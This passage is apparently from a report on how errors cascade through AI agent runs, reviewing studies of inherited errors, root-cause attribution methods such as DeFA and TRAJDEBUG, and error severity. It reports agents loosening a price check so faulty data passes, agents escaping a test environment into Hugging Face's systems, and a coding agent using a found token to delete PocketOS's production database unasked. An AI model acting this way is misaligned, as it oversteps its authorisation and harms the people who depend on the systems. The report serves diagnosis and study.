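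The way Rahman and colleagues label steps can also count one mistake several times. An agent often needs several steps to carry out one bad decision, such as writing a script, running it and copying its output. If each of these steps is labelled wrong, that one decision produces three errors in a row. Retries have the same effect, and repeated actions were among the most common faulty actions in the data. Some of the 40.4% and 58.1% must therefore come from this repeated counting.

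Other features of the data hide real chains. Because the rule judges each step by what the agent knew at the time, a sensible step that rests on an undetected false belief can count as correct. The agent that built a website in the wrong folder may have taken many such steps. In the two-state model, errors before a correct step have no effect on the steps after it. The model puts the chance of a wrong step five steps after an error at 5.5% in software engineering, barely above the overall rate of 4.8%, and at 15% in computer use, compared with 11% overall. A false belief in the agent's notes would not lose its effect at that rate, so the model can understate how far a chain reaches even while it overstates how strongly neighbouring errors are connected.

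More direct evidence comes from Rahman and colleagues, who used a language model to identify root and inherited errors. The share of root errors fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, as one would expect if errors spread. However, a late error has more earlier errors that a judge could identify as its cause, so even a judge that assigned causes carelessly would probably find more inherited errors toward the end.

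### Experiments that isolate inherited errors

The way to separate inheritance from difficulty is to give an agent the same task twice, once with the results of its earlier work and once with correct results in their place. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *CHAINSWE*, did this with software bugs. They collected 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects, 304 bugs in all, in the order in which the projects' developers had originally fixed them. Nearly all the chains had three bugs. (A "chain" here is a series of tasks, which may or may not contain a chain of errors.)

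Agents worked through the bugs in two main conditions. In one, each bug started from a codebase in which the developers' own fixes had replaced the agent's earlier work. In the other, the agent's patches stayed in place and it had to build on them. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Averaged over all of them, the share of bugs solved was:

| Position in the chain | Earlier bugs fixed correctly | Agent's own patches kept |
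|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 56% |
| Second | 63% | 35% |
| Third | 65% | 22% |

The later bugs were no harder than the first, since agents did slightly better on them when the earlier fixes were correct. The decline appeared only when agents had to work with their own patches.

Jin and colleagues attributed a failure to an agent's earlier patches if the agent failed to fix a later bug in code containing those patches but fixed it when given the correct codebase. This applied to 318 of 663 later failures, or 48%. The share was 43% for the second bug and 52% for the third.

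Chance could inflate these figures. Language models don't always give the same answer, so an agent might fail to fix a bug on one attempt and fix it on the next with nothing changed, and the main analysis does not mention repeated attempts. The averages in the table are a useful check because lucky and unlucky attempts roughly cancel out. For the second bug, agents failed 65% of the time on their own patches and 37% of the time on the correct code. The difference accounts for about 43% of the failures on their own patches. For the third bug, it accounts for about 55%. Both results are close to the figures from individual bugs, so luck is unlikely to be the main explanation.

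The results also fit p^n in one condition but not the other. With correct earlier fixes, agents solved 58.9% of all bugs. Cubing this gives 20%, and they solved 20.0% of complete chains. With their own patches, they solved only 36.5% of bugs, which predicts 5% of complete chains, but they completed 17.0%. The calculation is rough because it pools models of different strength, but the contrast is large. When an agent fixed the early bugs correctly, it seems to have done nearly as well on the later ones as it would have from the developers' code, and the losses were concentrated in chains that had already gone wrong.

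When the researchers could trace a failure to a single shared file, the earlier patch had changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much. In one case, the developers had edited five files to fix a bug, but the agent edited only the two mentioned in the bug report. A later test failed even though the agent had correctly changed the file being tested. In another case, an agent rewrote three files unrelated to its bug. A later bug involved two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed.

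These omissions may not all have been errors at the time. A bug report may give no hint of the supporting changes that later work will need, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a small portion of the failures may come from requirements nobody could have inferred. They also selected chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could solve more than half of the bugs when starting from correct code. This removes many bugs that agents would have failed to fix anyway, which raises the share of failures that earlier patches can explain. The 48% is good evidence that inheritance is common in this kind of work, but the figure would probably be lower in a codebase full of very hard bugs.

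Letting agents keep their conversation history from one bug to the next made almost no difference on average (36.9% of bugs solved, compared with 36.5%), although GPT-5.5 improved by almost five points. This is probably because the damage was in the code, and remembering the conversation could not undo it. The way the harness managed the history mattered more. When agents had to use their own patches, the share of bugs solved fell by 33% with the full history of each session and by 40% with automatic summaries. This is some evidence that summaries make inherited errors worse, which Rahman and colleagues could not test with their shorter runs.

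Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, ran a similar comparison on a smaller scale, with individual tool calls. In their tasks, a tool returns a number, the agent checks whether the number is odd or even, and a rule then determines which tool should receive it next. An agent that picks the wrong tool gets a wrong number, which can send it to another wrong tool. The researchers measured how often a model made the correct call when all the earlier calls had been correct (p), and how often it did so when it had to continue from its own earlier calls (g). They define propagation loss as:

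L = 1 − g/p

If a model made 60% of calls correctly after a correct history but only 30% after its own history, earlier errors would have halved its accuracy, and L would be 0.5.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, L was zero for tasks with one call, 0.15 for two calls, 0.39 for four, 0.69 for six and 0.68 for eight. A second small model, ALLaM 2 7B, reached 0.68 at six calls. Accuracy also declined when the history was correct, but much less. Llama's accuracy fell from 70% with one call to 57% with six when the history was correct, and to 18% with six when it used its own history.

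Noorain and colleagues found that their scoring had determined much of the result, so the numbers are weaker evidence of spreading errors than they appear. Each call was compared with a fixed correct sequence, and each tool transformed its input using constants that the model never saw. After one wrong call, the model held a wrong number and could not work out the right one. It could follow the rule perfectly from then on and still match nothing in the correct sequence. None of the 869 calls that followed an error counted as correct. Under this scoring, L is the chance that an earlier call went wrong, and the calculation is p^n again, with the assumption of no repair built into the test.

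They therefore scored the same answers again, this time counting a call as correct if it was the right next step from the number the model actually had. An earlier error still reduced accuracy, by 15% for Llama and 32% for ALLaM. If a model made 66% of its calls correctly when it had made no earlier error, these reductions would lower that to 56% or 45%. Its error rate would rise from 34% to 44% or 55%, making errors 1.3 to 1.6 times as likely. That is far below the 11 to 14 times in the step labels, although the two are hard to compare because these small models made so many errors to begin with.

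This experiment separates two effects that a log mixes together. Most of the loss came from carrying a wrong number forward, and a smaller part from following the rule less well after an error. The smaller effect resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found. The estimate is uncertain, however, with 89% intervals of 2% to 27% for Llama and 7% to 50% for ALLaM. ALLaM also tended to apply the odd-or-even rule backwards, so we may learn little from its results about agents that understand their task.

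Stronger models made too few errors for a good measurement. Qwen 3.6 27B made none in 298 calls. Llama 3.3 70B had no measurable loss in tasks with four calls, but only because nearly all its errors came at the end, when there were no later calls to affect. In tasks with six calls, its loss was 0.19, based on just 12 tasks. An agent can therefore look robust in short tests because its errors come late.

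### Do errors keep growing?

Streaks of errors in the two-state model end after two or three steps, which suggests that each error does not cause more than one further error on average. If it did, errors would multiply until nothing in the run was right. Song and Cai looked for this runaway growth in their puzzle by measuring how far small differences in an agent's state spread. They varied how many layers of earlier results each part of the puzzle depended on. With one layer, the differences stayed very small (0.12 on their scale). With two layers, they grew to about 1.9, but adding more layers, up to eight, had no further effect. The growth levelled off after about 7 to 12 steps.

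With two or more layers, a power law described the growth better than an exponential curve in about two thirds of the comparisons. In exponential growth, each error keeps producing new ones at the same rate, whereas under a power law the relative growth rate falls as errors spread. This slowdown is only partly reassuring, because a puzzle has a limited number of facts that an agent can get wrong and the growth had to level off eventually. A codebase or a customer database has much more room for errors.

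Song and Cai also found that agents did not get stuck in wrong beliefs in ALFWorld, the text simulation of household tasks. The probability of leaving a wrong state was 0.97, but the probability of leaving a successful state was also high, at 0.82. An agent that leaves a wrong belief may adopt another wrong one, and the frequent changes may partly result from how the researchers defined the states. The result is evidence against the idea that a false belief always persists, but it is weaker evidence that agents usually correct themselves.

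Longer tasks still allowed larger bursts of errors. Song and Cai measured a burst's size as the total error over consecutive bad steps, and the largest burst grew from 7 to 490 as they lengthened the puzzle. Errors can thus persist for a very long time even after they stop spreading to new parts of a task.

The most optimistic evidence comes from teams in which each agent revises the previous agent's answer. In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues gave teams of two or three agents questions on ten topics, such as vaccines and the Roman Empire. Every agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored each from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that the evidence supported less well. In teams of three, the score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Of the claims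 tracked between agents, only 7.3% became worse, while 35.2% were corrected and 19.4% moved closer to the evidence.

Much of this improvement may come from the choice of models. In teams of three, the last agent's average score matches the overall average for Llama 3 70B to six decimal places. The average of the first agents' scores matches the overall average for GPT-5.3. GPT-5.3 therefore appears to have written every first answer in the main runs, and Llama every last answer in teams of three, so the score would have fallen even if Llama had ignored the earlier answers. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried other orders. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it came last and 0.42 when it came first, so revision does seem to help, but much less than the main figures suggest.

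The revised answers were slightly less accurate, with factual accuracy falling from 0.789 to 0.769, and about 15% of the tracked claims disappeared or became worse through unnecessary correction. An answer can score better on unsupported claims just by containing fewer claims. The results stop at three agents, which is too few to show where a longer chain would settle.

These teams also worked under favourable conditions, because each agent could see the original question and rewrite the whole answer. An earlier error could therefore affect an agent only through the text. By contrast, the coding agents that Jin and colleagues tested received a codebase that their own patches had already changed, and a new bug report that contained no information about their earlier mistakes.

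## How can a series of errors be traced to one cause?

Researchers can separate inherited errors from unrelated ones by running a task twice, with and without the earlier mistakes. Someone investigating a real failure usually has only the log of one run, and must work out which errors are linked and where they began. Three tests can help show whether error A led to error B. The weakest is whether B came soon after A. A stronger test is whether the step containing B used output from the step containing A. The strongest is whether B disappears when someone corrects A and replays the run.

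### Three tests for an inherited error

A program can easily check how close together errors are, because it needs only the order of events. Closeness suggests a link, but errors can also cluster in hard tasks and during outages. The check misses some real links because an error's effects may appear much later. In 88 of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the symptom came a median of 5.5 steps after the error that caused it, and 126 steps after in the longest case. A program that looks back only three steps will miss most of these links, while one that looks back 30 steps will connect almost all errors, whether or not they are related.

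The second test requires reading what the steps contain. If a script includes a number that the agent misread in an earlier step, the log can be used to trace the error back to that step. A person or a language model has to find these connections, and a run of 100 steps has 4,950 pairs of steps that could be connected.

The test can suggest links that don't exist, because an agent may use a wrong value without harm or make a fresh mistake while handling it. Everything in the agent's context is an input to its next step, so the test is informative only if the later step relied on a particular piece of content. It also misses links that leave no trace in the text, as in self-conditioning.

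For the third test, an investigator restores the state just before A, replaces A with a correct step and lets the agent continue. *REFLECT* (2026) describes a method based on this idea, which proposes a suspect step, replays the run with that step patched, and uses a change from failure to success to refine the diagnosis. Replay requires a saved copy of the environment, rerunning everything after A, and someone who knows what the correct step would have been.

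A single replay is unreliable because the same input can lead an agent to different outputs, as Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* points out. Suppose an agent would repeat error B in 60% of replays even if nobody corrected error A. One corrected replay without B is then weak evidence that A caused B, since B would be absent by chance 40% of the time. Five such replays in a row would happen by chance only about 1% of the time (0.4^5 ≈ 0.01). The investigator doesn't know the 60% rate in advance, so they also need replays without the correction to estimate it. With five replays of each kind, testing a single link takes ten new executions.

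Some actions cannot be repeated safely, or at all. A replay connected to live systems could resend emails or make a payment twice. Ordinary software can attach a key to a payment so that the bank ignores duplicates, but Wang and colleagues note that an agent's model writes the request again, and the new version may not match the old key. It is safer to run the replay in a copy of the environment with simulated outside services, though the reliability of the result then depends on how accurate the copy is.

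Replay can also wrongly suggest that an error didn't matter, if a second error was enough to cause the same failure. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that led to the failure in at least 26 of their 95 runs (their paper gives 34 elsewhere). Correcting only one of the two faults might leave such a run failing. It helps to check whether error B itself has gone, not just whether the run now succeeds.

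Because the tests differ so much in strength, a diagnosis should state which test supports each link. Wang and colleagues mark every link as observed, supported by an intervention, or hypothesized.

### The tests applied to the price file

In the price-file run, the agent read amounts in cents as dollars at step 3, and an upload timed out at step 11 because the file server was overloaded.

| Error | Soon after another error? | Used something from step 3? | Gone if step 3 is corrected? |
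|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected import (step 5) | Yes | Yes, the script based on the assumption | Yes |
| Loosened price check (step 7) | Yes | Yes, the belief that the new prices were right | Yes |
| Emails to customers (step 9) | Yes | Yes, the wrong prices | Yes, in a copy with simulated email |
| Upload time-out (step 11) | Yes | No | No, if the server is just as overloaded |

The time-out passes only the first test. The report the agent was uploading may have listed the wrong prices, but an overloaded server would have timed out on any file. The second test therefore has to be based on what the error depended on, which can be only part of what the step handled.

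A careless investigator could still wrongly trace the time-out to the dollar assumption. If they corrected the assumption and replayed the run the next day, the server might have recovered by then, and the time-out would disappear anyway. A second replay without the correction would reveal the coincidence, because the time-out would disappear there too.

The third test also identifies more than one cause of the emails. If the agent had left the price check alone at step 7, the database would have kept rejecting the prices, and no customer would have received an email about them. Step 7 is therefore a cause of the emails, but it is not the root cause, because correcting step 3 would also have prevented the error at step 7. The investigator has to keep working backward until no earlier error explains the current one.

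### The first, decisive and last visible errors

Most studies look for the decisive error, which need not be the first error in the run. The usual definition comes from Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents that Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues published in 2025. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition: an error is decisive if correcting that step would have turned the failure into a success, assuming everything before it stayed the same and everything after it went correctly. If several steps qualify, the earliest one is the decisive error.

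Several steps often qualify. In the price-file run, the agent could have gone back to the supplier's note at any step from 3 to 8 and still imported the right prices. By step 9, the shop was already offering kettles at $1,999. Under the definition, the cause is step 3, which is also the first error in this run.

The first error can differ from the decisive one. Suppose, in the same example, that the agent had opened last year's price file at step 2, noticed the date and switched to the new one. The first error would then be at step 2, the decisive error at step 3 and the last visible error at step 11. An operator who started from the last visible error would investigate the file server, and one who started from the first error would investigate a mistake the agent had already corrected.

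Repaired slips like this are common. Qi and colleagues had three computer science students mark every error in 50 failed runs. They found 381, or between seven and eight per run. Leaving out the decisive error in each run, 331 remained:

- The agent later repaired 205 of them (62%).
- Another 104 (31%) persisted until the end.
- The remaining 22 (7%) stayed unrepaired but did no harm. In one case, an agent counted four search results as two, and no later decision depended on the number.

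Human annotators can also mistake a repaired error for the one that caused the failure. Wang and colleagues placed the origin of the failure later than the human label in 11 Who&When runs. In most of these, the labelled step was a real error that the agents later fixed, and a different error caused the failure.

### Searching a dependency graph: DeFA

A dependency graph applies the second test to a whole run. Each step is a point, and an arrow leads from it to any later step that used something from it. In a graph of the price-file run, arrows would lead from the dollar assumption in step 3 to the script, the database and the emails, but not to the time-out.

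Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, describe a system called DeFA that builds such a graph and searches it for the decisive error:

1. A language model works out the conventions of the log, such as how the harness records a tool request and its result. An ordinary program then uses these rules to connect each request to its result, and each delegated task to the work that followed.
2. DeFA divides a long log into segments. For each one, the model receives the full text of that segment and summaries of all the others.
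3. The model adds an arrow wherever a step used earlier content, and notes what the earlier step supplied and how the later one used it.
4. The model looks for steps that may have violated the task's requirements. It traces each suspect back to its sources and forward to its effects, which produces a second graph of how the failure spread.
5. The model compares the steps in the second graph and chooses the decisive error. It considers whether a correct step was possible at that point and whether it would have rescued the run.

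The last stage resembles a replay, but the model only estimates the result and DeFA never runs the agent again.

Following the arrows back to the first step does not always find the cause. In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and the team answered five at step 19. The graph connects these steps as 12 → 16 → 19. The table correctly listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it, but the second agent included *Wonder Woman 1984* instead of *Demon Slayer*. The correct count was six. DeFA chose step 16 as the cause, which matched the human label, although the path in the graph began at step 12.

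When the Who&When dataset came out in 2025, the best method found the decisive step in 14.2% of cases. Newer models and methods have since done better. Deng and colleagues tested the dataset's three original methods on three models from 2026, alongside DeFA and four other recent systems. The ranges below span the results from the three models.

| Method | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|
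| Read the whole log at once | 15–18% | 61–73% |
| Judge one step at a time | 22–27% | 59–61% |
| Repeatedly choose the half that contains the error | 32–38% | 61–65% |
| DeFA | 49–53% | 69–72% |

DeFA was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than the best competing system at identifying exact steps. The arrows seem to account for much of its accuracy. When the researchers removed them from the final decision but kept the same suspect steps, accuracy with one model fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

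DeFA's advantage is much smaller when any answer within three steps of the error counts as correct, and with one of the three models, reading the whole log at once did better than DeFA. But this target is easy to hit, because about two thirds of the runs average only around nine steps. Operators most need help with long runs, and on runs of 33 to 130 steps DeFA found the exact step only 17% of the time.

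DeFA did much better on a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, reaching 80% with its best model. The dataset's creators deliberately inserted the errors, and *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the runs average 7.5 steps. Reading the whole log at once already found 70% of the errors, so the 80% result is weak evidence of how DeFA would do on a long, natural failure.

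The original Who&When has a more serious problem. Its 184 runs include 58 longer ones from a hand-built team of agents, and 26 of these (45%) ended in the content-filter crash that Wang and colleagues found by scanning the logs. The harness supplied the final answer in 25 of those 26. The dataset's labels attribute four of these 25 failures to the coordinating agent, which the filter had stopped, and the other 21 to another agent, usually the one browsing the web.

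Even if the browsing agent made a mistake in some of these runs, correcting it might not have prevented the crash, so the labelled step may not be decisive by the dataset's own definition. A method that had learned to attribute failures to the browsing agent would still score well. The scan found no such crashes in the other 126 runs, so scores on those are more trustworthy.

### Following what became of each error: TRAJDEBUG

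A dependency graph can contain many errors that the agent later repaired. Qi and colleagues' system, TRAJDEBUG, therefore tries to determine what happened to each error before identifying one as the cause.

TRAJDEBUG first prepares three versions of every step in a run, from nearly the full text to a brief note on progress. A language model then goes through the run one step at a time. It reads the current step and the task instructions in full, the previous two steps in medium detail and everything earlier in brief. To report an error, the model must quote both the agent's wrong statement or action and the text it contradicts, such as an instruction or an earlier tool result. TRAJDEBUG discards the report if either quotation is missing.

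Next, TRAJDEBUG groups reports that contradict the same thing, so that it doesn't count the same mistake every time it reappears. In the price-file run, the dollar assumption, the script and the wrong import all contradict the supplier's note about cents, so they would count as one error that began at step 3.

The model then checks whether the agent resolved each error and whether the error left a lasting effect. An effect counts as lasting if the agent changed something irreversibly, if the error carried through to later steps or the final result, or if the agent needed more than half of the run to recover. TRAJDEBUG drops errors with no lasting effect, and the model chooses the decisive error from the rest. It does not choose the earliest by default, because an agent may lose a lot of time to one error and then fail because of another.

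Qi and colleagues tested TRAJDEBUG on 869 failed runs from seven sources. Averaged over the sources, it found the exact step 34.1% of the time. The same model found the step 25.7% of the time when it only read the log, and the best of seven models tested this way found it 31.3% of the time. TRAJDEBUG came first on five of the seven sources, but on the hand-built runs from Who&When it scored 22%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 28% by reading the log alone.

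The sources include 86 software runs averaging about 120 steps, which makes them a good test of long logs. At least two of three human annotators agreed on the decisive step in 92% of the runs. TRAJDEBUG found that step in 24.4% of the runs, compared with 17.4% for the best models reading the log directly. The difference is only six runs, so TRAJDEBUG's lead on long software tasks is uncertain.

Of TRAJDEBUG's parts, the shortened versions of the steps mattered most. Replacing them with a log cut off at a certain length lowered average accuracy on software and customer-service runs from 38.6% to 17.6%. The same model reached 30.1% with none of TRAJDEBUG's parts, so carefully analyzing the wrong part of a log can apparently be less accurate than reading the log quickly.

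More accurate diagnosis may also matter less in practice than these scores suggest. Qi and colleagues had an agent retry its failed tasks with advice based on each diagnosis. Average success over three sets of tasks rose from 78% to 89% with TRAJDEBUG's advice, and to 87% with advice from a model that had only read the log. The comparison doesn't include a retry without advice, so some of both gains may have come from trying again.

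### Finding the first mistake in a long run

Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake in failed runs, whether or not it was decisive. People had marked that mistake in each run, including 306 software repairs and 541 computer-use tasks.

| Model | Software: exact | Software: within three steps | Computer use: exact | Computer use: within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
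| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% |

No model found the first mistake in more than a third of the runs in either domain. The best model came within three steps of it about half the time, which could still save an engineer a lot of reading. Any such score also needs to be compared with the score of a simple rule, such as always naming the last step.

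Claude Opus 4.6 scored very low on software runs mostly because it reported no mistake in 68% of the failed runs. When it did report one, it identified the right step about 23% of the time, close to GPT-5.5's 27%.

Scores were higher on 38 failed biology runs, where the best model found 63% of first mistakes. These runs averaged fewer than 12 steps, so the models had fewer steps to choose from. The annotators were told to check each step independently, but they also saw a language model's suggestions as they worked, which may have brought their labels closer to the models' answers.

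Logs can be far longer than these. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Raj and colleagues note that investigators analyzed more than 70,000 messages and files, and that on each pass they found evidence they had missed before.

The researchers suspected that models stop searching records of this size too soon, so they tried a method called Continual Search. After a model gives its first diagnosis, it receives three more prompts to challenge that diagnosis by looking for evidence it has not yet examined. In a control version, the model is only told to reconsider.

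Raj and colleagues tested Continual Search on 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had to identify the right type of cause and were scored from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.471 to 0.608 with Continual Search, but only to 0.479 when it was told to reconsider. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.356 to 0.569 with either method, so telling that model to reconsider seems to have been enough.

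Finding the earliest harmful passage remained hard. In 33 failed runs by research agents, Claude Opus 4.8 located it in three at first and in five after Continual Search. On short runs, when a model had already read most of the evidence, more prompting often made it change its answer to a wrong one.

### Training a small model to find mistakes: Scout

The models in these tests had no special training in finding agents' mistakes. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with four billion parameters, for this task, using software and terminal runs in which every step was already labeled correct or wrong.

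The labels came without reasons, so the researchers gave them to Gemini 3 Flash and had it write an explanation for every step. They kept only explanations whose verdicts matched all the labels. Scout first learned to imitate these explanations for 1,904 runs. It then wrote four analyses of its own for each run, and a form of reinforcement learning favoured those with the higher rewards:

reward = 0.7 × step score + 0.3 × verdict score

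The verdict score is 1 if Scout correctly judges whether the run contains any mistake, and 0 otherwise. In a failed run, the step score is the share of wrong steps that Scout flags, multiplied by the share of correct steps that it does not flag. In a run without mistakes, the step score is 1 only if Scout flags nothing.

Suppose a failed run has 20 correct steps and four wrong ones. If Scout flags three of the wrong steps and leaves 18 of the correct ones unflagged, its step score is 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675. If its verdict is also right, the reward is 0.7 × 0.675 + 0.3, or about 0.77.

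About 91% of the steps in the training data are correct, so a model could label every step correct. Multiplying the two shares gives that strategy a step score of zero, whereas averaging them would give it 0.5 even though it catches no wrong steps. The verdict score helps early in training, when all four analyses of a failed run may miss every wrong step. Without it, all four would score zero, and Scout would have nothing to learn from.

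Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models on a test set of 258 runs, 133 of which had failed. They report the same for biology runs, which Scout was not trained on. They give no percentages in the text for either comparison, but they do for a related use, in which an agent attempts a task several times and Scout picks the attempt most likely to be correct.

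Success on Terminal-Bench was 90.2% when Scout chose, 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose, and 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On a set of 500 software repairs, Scout reached 78.0% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 77.4%, a difference of three tasks. The larger gain, on Terminal-Bench, came in the kind of work that made up most of Scout's training. These results depend on recognizing a successful run, which is easier than finding the step where a failed run went wrong.

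### Runs without a single cause

Tracing a series of errors to one cause requires finding the first mistake and showing which later errors came from it. Rahman and colleagues used a language model to identify these inherited errors and name the step that caused each one. Their two judges agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.64), but this agreement provides limited support because both were Gemini models, which may share tendencies, and there were no human labels to check them against.

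The judgments still offer some guidance on where to look. The share of mistakes classified as root errors fell from 58% to 39% during a run, so a late mistake is more likely to have an earlier cause. The judge also classified 75% of mistakes about tools and the environment as root errors, along with 69% of reasoning mistakes, but only 35% of faulty actions. An invalid command is therefore a good reason to check earlier steps, while a wrong assumption about which software is installed may well be the root error.

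About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point. The share ranged from 28% for biology to 50% for software repairs. A program that must select one step will do so even in these runs, and an engineer who corrects only that step may see the task fail again.

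## Why does severity grow with chain length, and when does it not?

A chain of ten errors is usually worse than a chain of two, but some chains of ten do no harm at all. Whether length matters depends on what each further error does. Another error can make a cascade more serious because:

- it corrupts something that was still correct
- it adds to the work that somebody will have to undo
- it gives the agent another opportunity to do something irreversible
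- it is further evidence that the agent won't correct itself

### More things are corrupted

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a single error spreads. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through a series of sums, with each stage using the previous stage's result. The researchers planted an error near the start, varied the number of stages from three to seven, and counted how many later stages came out wrong. The planted error was either a failed tool call or what they call a latent error, such as a false value in the agent's context or an ambiguous instruction.

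The results for latent errors were:

| Stages in the pipeline | Later stages the error could reach | Later stages corrupted, on average | Share corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.93 | 93% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.85 | 93% |
| 5 | 3 | 2.80 | 93% |
| 6 | 4 | 3.63 | 91% |
| 7 | 5 | 4.67 | 93% |

The number of corrupted stages rose fivefold, but the share of stages corrupted (calculated here from the published averages) barely changed. Longer pipelines had more stages for errors to reach, but errors were no more likely to spread from one stage to the next.

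Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the growth is "partly by design", because every stage takes in the previous stage's output. Three of the four kinds of latent error corrupted every later stage at every length. The fourth, an ambiguous instruction, corrupted fewer because the agent sometimes guessed its meaning correctly. The experiment therefore illustrates well how corruption accumulates when each stage depends on the one before, but it can't show how often real tasks are like that. It also counts wrong stages rather than measuring harm.

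Errors from failed tool calls did not spread, whatever the length of the pipeline, because the agent did the sums itself. When the researchers presented the same sums as a loan application passing through four roles, a failed tool call corrupted 0.6 later stages on average, and the agent reached the right final answer 70% of the time. The agent's ability to do without the tool probably mattered as much as the error message, since an agent can add two numbers itself but can't work out the contents of a customer database it has failed to open.

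Repeating a step did not repair the latent errors because the planted error was still there the second time. When also told to look for anomalies and correct them, the agent recovered in 67% of cases if it had a trusted earlier value to compare with, but in only 8% if it didn't. In a longer chain, an agent receives more wrong results but may have no better way to recognize them.

### There is more to undo

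If the agent in the price-file run had noticed its mistake about cents after step 4, it could have fixed it with a small change to the conversion script. By the end of step 8, the agent had imported the prices into the live database, so the shop also had to restore the price check, correct the prices, and deal with anyone who had ordered at the wrong price. If the shop had corrected the database but not the script, the next import would have brought the wrong prices back.

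Correct work can also make an error harder to repair. If the shop restores the whole database from a backup made before the import, it loses every valid order that has arrived since. The difficulty of a repair therefore depends on everything that people and programs have built on the error or stored beside it, and chain length doesn't measure most of this.

Repair doesn't always become harder as errors spread. If the shop's software rebuilt the price table from the supplier's file every night, someone could correct the script once and rerun it, and a thousand wrong prices would take no more work to fix than one. Rerunning the script would not correct the emails the agent sent to 400 customers at step 9.

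### The chance of an irreversible action accumulates

Suppose that each error in a chain has the same chance, r, of including an action that nobody can undo. The chance that at least one of k errors does so is:

1 − (1 − r)^k

If r is 5%, the chance is 5% after one error, 23% after five and 40% after ten.

The calculation assumes that r is the same for every error, that the errors are independent in this respect, and that nobody intervenes. The 5% figure is invented. An agent that can only read files might have an r of zero, in which case the chance would stay at zero however long the chain became. An agent with the password to a live database might have a much higher r.

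Differences between agents also slow the accumulation. If half of all chains had an r of 10% and the other half had an r of zero, the average would still be 5%, but the chance of an irreversible action within ten errors would be 33%, because more errors in the harmless chains add no risk.

The formula forecasts risk before the chain starts. If ten errors have passed without an irreversible action, the chance of one at the eleventh is still 5% under the same assumptions, not 40%. A long chain that has done nothing irreversible is more dangerous than a short one only if it will probably continue for longer, or if its next error is more likely to be destructive.

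### A long chain suggests that the agent is stuck

There is some reason to expect a long chain to continue. Suppose half of all cascades happen in tasks with good feedback, where the agent has a 50% chance of correcting itself after each error, and half in tasks with poor feedback, where the chance is 10%. An observer who can't tell which kind of task it is would put the chance of a correction after the first error at 30%, the average of the two.

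After five errors without a correction, the observer can be about 95% sure that the task has poor feedback. An agent fails to correct itself five times in a row 59% of the time with poor feedback (0.9^5), but only 3% of the time with good feedback (0.5^5). The observer's estimate of the chance of a correction after the next error has therefore fallen to 12%, even though the five errors did not make correction any harder in this example.

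We can learn something from five failures to self-correct only if the chance of self-correction varies between agents or tasks. It seems to vary a lot. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents recovered from a first mistake far more often in software repairs than in terminal tasks. This supports the reasoning but doesn't measure how recovery changes with chain length. A good measurement would have to compare long and short chains within the same kind of task.

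The argument also applies only to uncorrected errors. An agent that has made ten small errors and fixed each of them has given some evidence that it can recover. If repaired errors stayed in the count, that agent would rank as the most worrying case.

### PocketOS: a short chain with serious consequences

An agent that logs twenty errors trying to open missing files may only waste time, but a single deletion can be a disaster. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-rental firms manage reservations, payments and customer records.

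The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion happened on 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Techzine reports that the agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it had a problem with its credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It tried to solve the problem itself and sent a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the database, to delete a storage volume. The volume held the production data, which PocketOS's customers were using.

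Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found an access token (a stored key that lets a program log in) on the user's machine, and that the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's programming interface accepted the deletion request and carried it out at once, with no way to undo it. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

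Abdelwahab has an interest in blaming the agent, but several of these details reflect badly on Railway, which makes them more credible. They also match what PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had already said publicly.

Other details come mainly from Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) quotes his post of 25 April, which gave the nine-second figure and said the backups were gone too. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reports that PocketOS was left with a three-month-old backup. Crane described spending hours helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. He said some rental firms could not find records for people arriving to pick up their cars. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, puts the disruption at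 30 hours, also based on Crane's account.

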